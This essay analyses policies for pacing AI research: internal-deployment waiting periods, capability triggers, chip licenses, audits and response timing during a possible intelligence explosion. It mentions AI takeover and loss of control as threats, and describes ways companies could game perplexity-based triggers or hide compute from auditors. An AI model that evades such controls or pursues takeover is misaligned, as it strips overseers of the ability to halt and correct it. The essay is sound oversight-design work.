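These losses add up, because every later model also arrives late. Suppose a company improves its model continuously, research speed is proportional to software efficiency, and r is 1, so that software would normally double every d days. With a wait of W days, the model doing the research is always W days old. The new doubling time, D, is then

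D = d × 2^(W/D)

If software would otherwise double every 30 days, a 60-day wait before using each new model lengthens the doubling time to 60 days. The model in use is then one doubling behind the newest, so research runs at half speed.

| Doubling time with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | 180-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 days | 150 days | 178 days | 194 days | 238 days |
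| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days | 102 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days | 37 days | 59 days |

A waiting period slows the fastest loop most. A 60-day wait makes the 141-day doubling time about a quarter longer, but the seven-day doubling time about four times as long. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The table probably overstates the effect. With Davidson and Houlden's median value for p, under which extra research labor matters less, a 60-day wait lengthens a 30-day doubling time only to 41 days. Researchers might also find ways to run the old model with less compute, and could then use more copies of it without waiting.

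### What the simulations predict

Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress could accelerate. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because research continues during the wait with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

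The AI Futures Project ran its own estimates for two earlier milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays that are broadly in line with those of Gould and Bostock:

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
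| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The longer wait in Lifland's estimates starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some waits by improving its models in small steps.

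The two sets of results are not independent, because they come from the same group's modeling. A different assumption about research could matter far more than the wait. In *AI Takeoff* (2026), the forum user ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures Project's model and assumed that AI would be slow to learn whether an experiment's result has real value. On that assumption, AI could do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. When ronbodkin let AI improve at judging results as fast as it does in the original model, the date moved to June 2027. This 20-month gap is about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock get from a 60-day wait.

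Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

A 14-day wait can achieve more than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new model for as long as the rule lasts, while the delay happens once. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can also keep using the best models they have to look for better algorithms, then use whatever they find when training starts in January, so they recover most of the lost time. The wait slows the research itself by keeping the best model out of it.

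### Is a short delay worth having?

Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not add that much time. Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, calculates more simply that six waits of 14 days would give the world 84 extra days, if six more generations of models remain before the company loses control and nothing improves during the waits. He calls this hopelessly inadequate and wants Anthropic to stop. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long because research continues during each wait in their simulation.

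Larger restrictions could have larger effects. Dean and Larsen estimate that the intelligence explosion would come a year later if, starting in January 2027, companies used at most 15% of their computing to make AI more capable. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China.

One argument for a short wait is that it leaves time for testing. Even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one. Simpler tests take much less time, and Lifland sees value in companies practicing the method before they need it.

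A delay also sets back a company more than it sets back the field. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as arguing that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Lifland's figure of two to three days covers only the delay in AI progress, not any benefit from better security.

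Whether the United States can accept longer delays depends on its lead over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks it can, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. But a company that waits alone gives its American rivals an advantage. According to Häggström, Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

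### Which model has to wait?

A company saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and the law has to specify which of them starts the waiting period. To settle this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from a checkpoint's exact weights. The company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, at first 10 and perhaps eventually 90.

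The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements would count together, so a company couldn't avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into small steps. A company that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

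The company could continue training during the wait. Annawang argues that a ban on further training would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, while better algorithms piled up unused. But with continued training, the next checkpoint may be much better by the time the first is ready for use. That checkpoint would still have to go through its own waiting period before it could be used in research.

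### Designing a trigger

A waiting period delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. A trigger restricts research only after a warning sign appears, but someone has to decide which signs count. An early proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), used tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. If a developer's model failed a set of tests, the developer would pause certain research, and other developers would learn of the result and pause related work. They would resume only after reaching specified safety thresholds.

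OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train past a certain level until people were better able to understand and monitor AI. Larsen and colleagues show that a company could cheat with a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score, but it could still be extremely capable.

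An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could also change how it splits text into units, or train a model to predict several units at once. It might then be unclear whether the company was cheating or had a good technical reason. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and try to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. Like pretraining loss, perplexity doesn't measure gains from later training, and Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that such gains could turn an existing model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor the limit, alongside other measures, because companies could improve the standard over time.

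A trigger would be harder to game if it combined several measures, such as perplexity, test scores and the computing power behind them. It also needs a numerical threshold, a set of tests and a person or body to do the measuring. Anthropic's threshold of progress twice as fast as before led to months of disagreement over whether the company had reached it. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would judge, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare one dataset for testing every company's models.

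The rule should also state how much computing power a company may use once the trigger fires. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a company cuts research on capabilities from 64% of its computing to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company still earns money from its chips, so a false alarm costs it less. But if it keeps adding chips, the amount of research it can do with 19% of its computing will grow. A limit set as a fixed quantity, such as a tenth of what the company used at the end of 2026, would avoid that problem.

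Finally, the rule needs conditions for restarting. Without them, companies and officials have to negotiate them once the halt has begun, as they did for 18 days over Fable 5. A sudden restart could also undo much of the delay. Suppose large training runs stop for 90 days, but researchers keep doubling software efficiency every 30 days. The first run after the halt would start with software eight times as efficient. Lifting the limit gradually would reduce this jump, and Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict the build-up of unused algorithms as well.

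A trigger could tighten chip licenses in steps. Suppose each chip has a one-week license. When a first threshold is crossed, the authorizers start issuing one-day licenses instead. Chips keep running, and within a week all of them are on daily licenses, provided nobody has saved up weekly licenses. If the authorizers then stop renewing, chips run for another half a day on average, instead of three and a half days. A second, higher threshold could stop renewals, or limit new licenses to approved uses such as serving customers.

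### False alarms and the second check

If a daily check gives a false alarm 1% of the time and one alarm is enough to stop work, research halts needlessly between three and four times a year on average. If every halt took 18 days to lift, as the restrictions on Fable 5 did, companies would lose nearly eight weeks a year.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of companies grows. If one company's alarm stops all of them, as in the strictest version of a coordinated pause, five companies with one check each would cause about 18 false alarms a year.

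Requiring alarms on two days in a row greatly reduces false halts. If each day's error is independent of the last, the chance that two given days are both wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A false halt then happens about once in 28 years for one company, or once in five and a half years for five. The halt comes at least a day later, but even software that doubles every week gains only about 10% in a day.

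The delay is one day only if the check always detects a real acceleration. If it sometimes misses one, two alarms in a row may take much longer:

| Chance that a check detects a real acceleration | Average number of daily checks until one alarm | Average number until two alarms in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 110 |

Requiring a second alarm is therefore a good safeguard only if the check is sensitive. With a 10% chance of detection, the rule would add more than three months of delay.

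The figure of 28 years also assumes that errors are independent, which they often would not be. If test answers have leaked into a model's training data, its score will be misleadingly high every time the test is run. Suppose 1% of daily checks are still wrong, but each error has a 50% chance of repeating the next day. A rule that requires two alarms in a row would then cause a false halt about once a year. Repeating the same measurement mostly guards against random noise, so a different auditor could run the second check with different tests to make it more independent.

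The staged response described above is another compromise. The first alarm could shorten licenses while the second check runs, and a second alarm could stop renewals. A single false alarm would then require some extra signing but would not delay research.

### Could chips enforce either rule?

A chip's meter counts operations the same way whether a model is designing its successor, testing safety or answering a customer. Anthropic's waiting period prohibits only the first of these, so an ordinary license that counts operations could not enforce the rule without also stopping permitted work.

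Auditors can make the distinction by checking company records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on AI research, including delays to a model's internal use, require audited reports of what companies do with their computing. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error in such reports to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. A company with 100,000 chips that hid 6% of its computing would be hiding the equivalent of 6,000 chips, four times the 1,500 that would escape a halt at the rate in *Plan A*.

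More advanced chips could check a model's hash against a signed list and block the model from running at full scale until its waiting period had ended. In the meantime, companies could test it on a small group of chips set aside for safety work. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so every new version would need its own entry. Chips would also have to permit training without allowing the unfinished model to do research.

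Even then, the chip could not identify who was asking the questions. Once a model is available to customers, the company's own researchers could use it in much the same way. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes delays to internal use from "uniform" delays, which also cover customers. A uniform delay would be much easier for chips to enforce, because nobody outside the testing group could use the new model. But customers would have to wait for better models, and companies would have to wait for the income from them.

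A trigger is easier to enforce with chips if it requires a complete stop, since the authorizers need only withhold licenses. But chips can't detect when the trigger's conditions are met, because those depend on test scores and company records that never pass through a chip's meter. A trigger that restricts research but not service to customers requires information about how chips are used, both to determine when it applies and to enforce the limit. For now, both rules would depend mainly on auditors and on companies' cooperation.

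### The case against waiting for proof of danger

Some proposals would slow AI development only when a company can't show that its next model is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes how this would work. Before using or releasing a model, a company would present a safety case, an argument that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

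Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A model can also be dangerous before anyone uses it. If a company's security is poor, a rival could steal the algorithms or the model while the auditors were still reading the safety case.

Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgment, under strong pressure to let work continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, with official approval. Other countries would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, and a pause that begins without warning would leave them little time to coordinate.

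Supporters of safety cases can reply that a general slowdown delays useful AI even when the models are safe, and may help a less careful rival. Westover agrees that risk assessment should influence the pace, and accepts that safety cases could also stop development for too long. The two sides disagree about what companies should do while the science of risk assessment is immature. Amodei would use both a waiting period for every significantly better model and a government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

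The objection that braking would come too late also applies to automatic triggers if their thresholds are close to the danger. A trigger based on the pace of research can fire earlier than one based on proven harm, because nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous. But somebody still has to measure the pace correctly.

Westover would start restricting research now. One option is a six-month lag, which in the simple model above would lengthen a seven-day doubling time to about two months. A stricter option is to ban the use of any model made after January 2026 for AI research. That would break the loop, because better models could never take over the research, although people could still make progress with the older ones. Each month, the gap between the models companies had and the ones they were allowed to use would widen, increasing the reward for breaking the rule.

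## Adding up the delays and comparing them with the speed of progress

Whether a government can wait for an alarm or has to restrict research beforehand depends on how long its whole response takes. Three invented regimes show the range. In the slow regime, auditors visit every quarter and officials work out each step as they go. In the middle regime, companies report every month to officials who have prepared. In the fast regime, computers check every day, and a trigger agreed in advance takes the place of a decision. Every input in this table is an assumption:

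| Stage | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next check (mean) | 45 days (quarterly audits) | 15 days (monthly reports) | 0.5 days (daily checks) |
| Assessing | 14 days | 3 days | 0.5 days |
| Deciding | 14 days | 3 days | None |
| Waiting for licenses to expire (mean) | 45 days (90-day licenses) | 3.5 days (7-day licenses) | 0.5 days (daily licenses) |
| **Mean total** | **118 days** | **24.5 days** | **1.5 days** |
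| **Worst case** | **208 days** | **43 days** | **2.5 days** |

The totals assume that the first check detects the acceleration and that no owner has saved up licenses. They leave out the time needed to confirm the halt, and they cover only chips that need a license.

The slow regime is close to what current rules and hardware would allow. California's SB 53 requires a summary of internal risks every three months by default, and the shortest license that Petrie's firmware design permits on a chip with 20 spare bits of memory is 91 days. Two weeks for assessment is optimistic. METR took eleven weeks at Anthropic and describes much of what it saw there as open to several plausible interpretations. Two weeks for a decision is between the day or so that officials needed to decide about Fable 5 and the three years they spent on remote access to chips.

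The middle regime needs new rules. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests standardized reports to governments and auditors on matters such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and AI's share of the research, but it doesn't set an interval. Three days is also the time New York's RAISE Act gives a company to report a safety incident, and a seven-day license is close to Petrie's example of 6.8 days.

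The fast regime needs constant access to a company's data. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations to monitor key figures. The half day for assessment gives a computer time to repeat the test on fresh data. Petrie's later chip design uses daily licenses, but nobody has built it.

### Growth during the delay

With the growth formula and the three reference speeds, the mean delays give:

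| Regime | Mean delay | Doubling every 141 days | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 118 days | 1.8× | 15× | about 119,000× |
| Middle | 24.5 days | 1.1× | 1.8× | 11× |
| Fast | 1.5 days | 1.01× | 1.04× | 1.2× |

At today's average pace of software progress, even the slow regime keeps growth below a factor of two. If software doubles every month, the slow regime fails and the middle one works fairly well. If it doubles every week, only the fast regime keeps growth small.

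The figure of 119,000 is a sign that the response has failed, not a forecast. Reaching it would take nearly 17 doublings in four months, when training one leading model takes about three months. It would also use up five of the six tenfold increases that Davidson and Houlden allow, at the low end of their range, before software reaches its limits. Progress would almost certainly slow before then, but a response that is still unfinished after so many possible doublings hasn't restrained it.

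Forethought's simulation also suggests which column to look at. It assumes that the amount of research labor software can supply has recently doubled every three months. The median speed-up after full automation, a factor of 8, would cut that doubling time to about 11 days. The slow regime would then allow growth of about 1,300-fold, the middle regime 4.4-fold and the fast regime 10%.

Using mean delays makes all three regimes look better than they are, because a late response allows more extra growth than an equally early one prevents. Suppose software doubles every week, and one response takes one week while another takes three. The mean delay of two weeks implies fourfold growth, but actual growth is twofold in one case and eightfold in the other, an average of fivefold. In the slow regime, with a 30-day doubling time, average growth is 22-fold, compared with the 15-fold in the table.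 With a seven-day doubling time, it is about 11 million-fold rather than 119,000-fold, and the higher figure is even less reliable as a forecast.

If each quarterly audit has only a 50% chance of detecting the problem, the mean total delay rises from 118 days to 208, the previous worst case. With a 30-day doubling time, the formula then gives infinite average growth, because each further miss is half as likely as the last but gives software another 90 days to improve eightfold. Rare long delays therefore dominate the average. A more useful measure for planners is the time within which 19 out of 20 responses are complete. In the slow regime, that is about 180 days if the first audit always detects the problem, long enough for 63-fold growth.

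### Which stage takes longest

In the slow regime, waiting for an audit and waiting for licenses to expire take 45 days each on average, and people take the other 28. Changing one stage at a time gives:

| Change to the slow regime | Mean delay | Growth if software doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 118 days | 15× |
| 7-day licenses | 76.5 days | 5.9× |
| Monthly reports | 88 days | 7.6× |
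| 6 days to assess and decide | 96 days | 9.2× |
| All three | 24.5 days | 1.8× |

Cutting licenses from 90 days to seven saves more time than either of the other changes, but it helps little while audits stay quarterly. The other 73 days of delay would remain, and software that doubled every week would still improve almost 2,000-fold over the total delay. Moving from weekly to daily licenses would save only three more days. If half of all audits miss the acceleration, seven-day licenses shorten the total delay by only a fifth, from 208 days to 166.5.

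In the middle regime, waiting for the next report takes 15 of the 24.5 days. Weekly reports would save 11.5 days, while daily licenses would save three and cause more accidental stops. The total also depends heavily on a quick assessment. If specialists needed eleven weeks, as METR did, it would rise to 98.5 days, with assessment taking nearly four fifths of that time.

In the fast regime, no single stage makes up most of the delay, so any added delay matters. A human decision as quick as the one on Fable 5 would add about a day, bringing the mean to 2.5 days. If each chip instead kept two days of allowance in reserve against network failures, the mean would more than double, to 3.5 days.

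Because the delays add up, cutting a day from any stage has the same effect on growth. A regulator can therefore start with whichever delay is easiest to shorten. For example, requiring more frequent reports would save time without new chips.

### How early the alarm must sound

An alarm that sounds at the danger level comes too late, because software keeps improving during the response. If the response takes L days and software doubles every d days,

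alarm level = danger level ÷ 2^(L/d)

The trigger margin, 2^(L/d), is the factor by which the alarm level must be below the danger level. The L days start when software crosses the alarm level, even if nobody finds out until the next check.

Suppose that danger begins when software is 100 times as efficient as it is now, and that its efficiency doubles every 30 days. In the slow regime, the mean delay of 118 days requires a margin of 15, so the alarm must sound when software reaches about 6.5 times today's efficiency. But about half of all responses take longer than the mean and would come too late. Covering the worst case of 208 days requires a margin of 122, which puts the alarm level below today's efficiency, so the government should already be restricting research. In the middle regime, even the worst case requires a margin of only 2.7, so the alarm level can be set at 37 times today's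 efficiency.

These margins assume that the doubling time stays at 30 days. In the simplest model with r = 1.2, the first five doublings take about 121 days instead of 150. A response of 118 days would therefore meet almost five doublings instead of almost four, and the margin rises from 15 to 29. The alarm would have to sound at 3.5 times today's efficiency instead of 6.5. With Davidson and Houlden's median value for p, under which extra research labor matters less, the change is smaller:

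| Length of the response | Margin if every doubling takes 30 days | Margin with r = 1.2 and p = 0.3 | Margin with r = 1.2 in the simplest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 days (middle, mean) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 43 days (middle, worst case) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 118 days (slow, mean) | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| 208 days (slow, worst case) | 122 | 219 | about 4,800 |

Compounding hardly matters to a response that takes less than one or two doublings, but it can overwhelm a long one. Besides saving days, a quick response therefore makes the necessary margin less dependent on r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r at 1.07 for the efficiency of running models, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simplest model, the margin for a 24.5-day response stays between 1.7 and 1.8 over that interval. For a 118-day response, the margin is 4.5 at the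 bottom of the interval. At the top, no margin is large enough, because software becomes infinite in the model after 88 days. A government that can respond within a month doesn't need to settle the dispute over r before it sets an alarm, but it does need to know the current doubling time.

It would also have to keep updating the margin. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. If the doubling time fell from 141 days to 14, the margin for the middle regime would rise from 1.1 to 3.3, and an alarm still set to the old margin would sound too late.

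### If the danger level is unknown

The formula depends on a danger level that nobody knows. Suppose experts agree only that danger begins somewhere between 10 and 1,000 times today's software efficiency. That range covers 6.6 doublings, or about 200 days if efficiency doubles every 30 days. By comparison, moving from the middle regime to the fast one saves only 23 days. A government that sets its threshold at the low end may therefore stop research more than six months too early, and one that sets it at the high end may act more than six months too late.

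People may also mean different things by danger. The AI Futures Project, which wants regulators to limit the risk of an irreversible AI takeover, points out that such a takeover would probably happen in many steps. An early threshold might be when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data center, and a late one might be the death of more than a billion people. Early thresholds may be harder to agree on, but governments could lose the power to intervene well before AI passed a late one. Only an early threshold makes sense for a chip-level restraint, because someone must still be able to stop the chips.

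One way to gain time is to base the alarm on a forecast. Kaplan notes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after its first phase of training. If a company had to submit such a forecast before a large run, the response could begin before the model existed. The forecast would give little information about gains from later training, so it could supplement an alarm based on finished models but not replace it.

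### Efficiency as a stand-in for capability

The growth figures above all measure software efficiency, but governments worry about what AI can do. Tadepalli's model defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing. A lasting acceleration needs both to improve quickly. If AI only gets more efficient, research has to wait for people to do the tasks it can't, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

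When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from past data, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which gives some support to an alarm based on efficiency, since efficiency is more likely to hold the process back. But published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

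An efficiency alarm could also miss a sudden gain in capability, because the number of operations needed for an old task might not change. Tadepalli estimates that with each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. If people were still doing 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4%. By Tadepalli's formula, the maximum amount of research a company could do with unlimited AI labor would then rise about tenfold. The model leaves out the computing that experiments and training need, so the real effect could be much smaller.

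*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the same progress in capability can look explosive on one scale and modest on another. Suppose an AI system used to make one mistake in every 100 hours of work and now makes one in every 10,000. The average time between mistakes has grown a hundredfold, but the share of hours without a mistake has risen only from 99% to 99.99%. An alarm set for a tenfold increase would go off if it tracked the time between mistakes, but it could never go off if it tracked the share, which cannot exceed 100%.

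Tests can also saturate, as Anthropic's have. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, but according to Ord, its tasks went up to only 16 hours of human work and METR did not consider the test usable beyond that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If a regulator's threshold for acting were above the highest level a test could measure, the test could not show that AI had reached the threshold, so the regulator would need harder tests ready before then.

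### Training and testing slow the loop

Smooth doubling also leaves out the time needed to turn a better method into a better model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) compares simple models of an intelligence explosion with and without this step. In one version, the level of software becomes infinite after about five months if every improvement takes effect immediately. If new models have to be trained from scratch, this takes 16 months when the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months when the first run lasts 30 days.

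This considerably improves the chances of acting in time in the slow regime. A response of 118 days takes up more than three quarters of a five-month explosion but only about a quarter of a 16-month one. If each training run took 100 days, a company could train at most one or two new models from scratch in that time. In the middle regime it could not start and finish a run, though it might complete one already under way.

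Forethought estimates that retraining makes the acceleration take only about 20% longer if companies shorten their training runs in advance. Its simple models also leave out improvements to AI systems that have already been trained, which could allow a very fast intelligence explosion even if training from scratch stayed slow. So a government can't assume it has three months just because a large training run takes that long.

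Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, and distinguishes it from the doubling time:

doubling time = generation time ÷ number of doublings per generation

If each turn takes 30 days and makes software four times as efficient, the doubling time is 15 days. As long as turns can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any period, so software efficiency can't become infinite in that period, however much it gains in each turn. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, because every way of improving AI takes some time. Safety tests before each new model is used would raise that minimum.

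Progress in steps gives officials more time, but it can also require a larger margin between the alarm level and the danger level. Suppose each turn takes 30 days and makes software four times as efficient. If software is just below the alarm level when a turn ends, it jumps to almost four times that level. A response of 24.5 days finishes before the next turn does, so there is no further gain, but the margin must still be at least 4. The smooth formula, with a doubling time of 15 days, would give a margin of only 3.1. If the response took 43 days, another turn would finish in the meantime and the margin would have to be 16, compared with 7.3 under the smooth formula.

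To calculate this, a regulator has to know how long each generation takes and how much the software improves from one to the next. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the first phase of training and for the later reinforcement learning. The doubling time alone would not be enough, because a company that improves its software fourfold every month has the same doubling time as one that improves it twofold every 15 days.

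### What a drill would measure

Most of the delay estimates for the three regimes come from separate pieces of evidence. Nobody has timed the whole chain, but a drill could. An outside team could add invented test results showing software that doubles every 30 days to the data auditors receive, without telling them when the acceleration starts. The team would record when a check first flags the results, when specialists agree on what they mean, when the authorizers stop signing, and when the last chip in a test group stops. The test group could be a few hundred chips with real licenses, doing work that can wait.

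These times would replace the assumptions in the table. The drill would also show how many checks missed the acceleration, how many chips kept running on saved licenses, and how long it took to restart everything. Planners would learn more about the worst case by repeating the drill on a holiday weekend, or with one authorizer out of reach, than on an ordinary working day.

The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to pilot its proposals so that good versions are ready "on a moment's notice". It also recommends choosing the auditors and settling what they may see in advance, which would shorten the assessment. Chan and colleagues call for emergency response plans, ways to pause particular research jobs in a data center, and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. A war game needs no special chips, so governments could use one now to measure how long the assessment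 and the decision take. They would have to wait for working licenses before they could time the remaining steps.

People may decide faster in a drill than in a real emergency, because a drill doesn't cost any company billions of dollars or lead to lawsuits. A drill with cooperative companies also can't show how long an owner who resists could keep chips running. Even if 20 drills in a row all finished in time, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A regulator should therefore base the trigger margin on the slowest drill and add time in case a real response takes longer.
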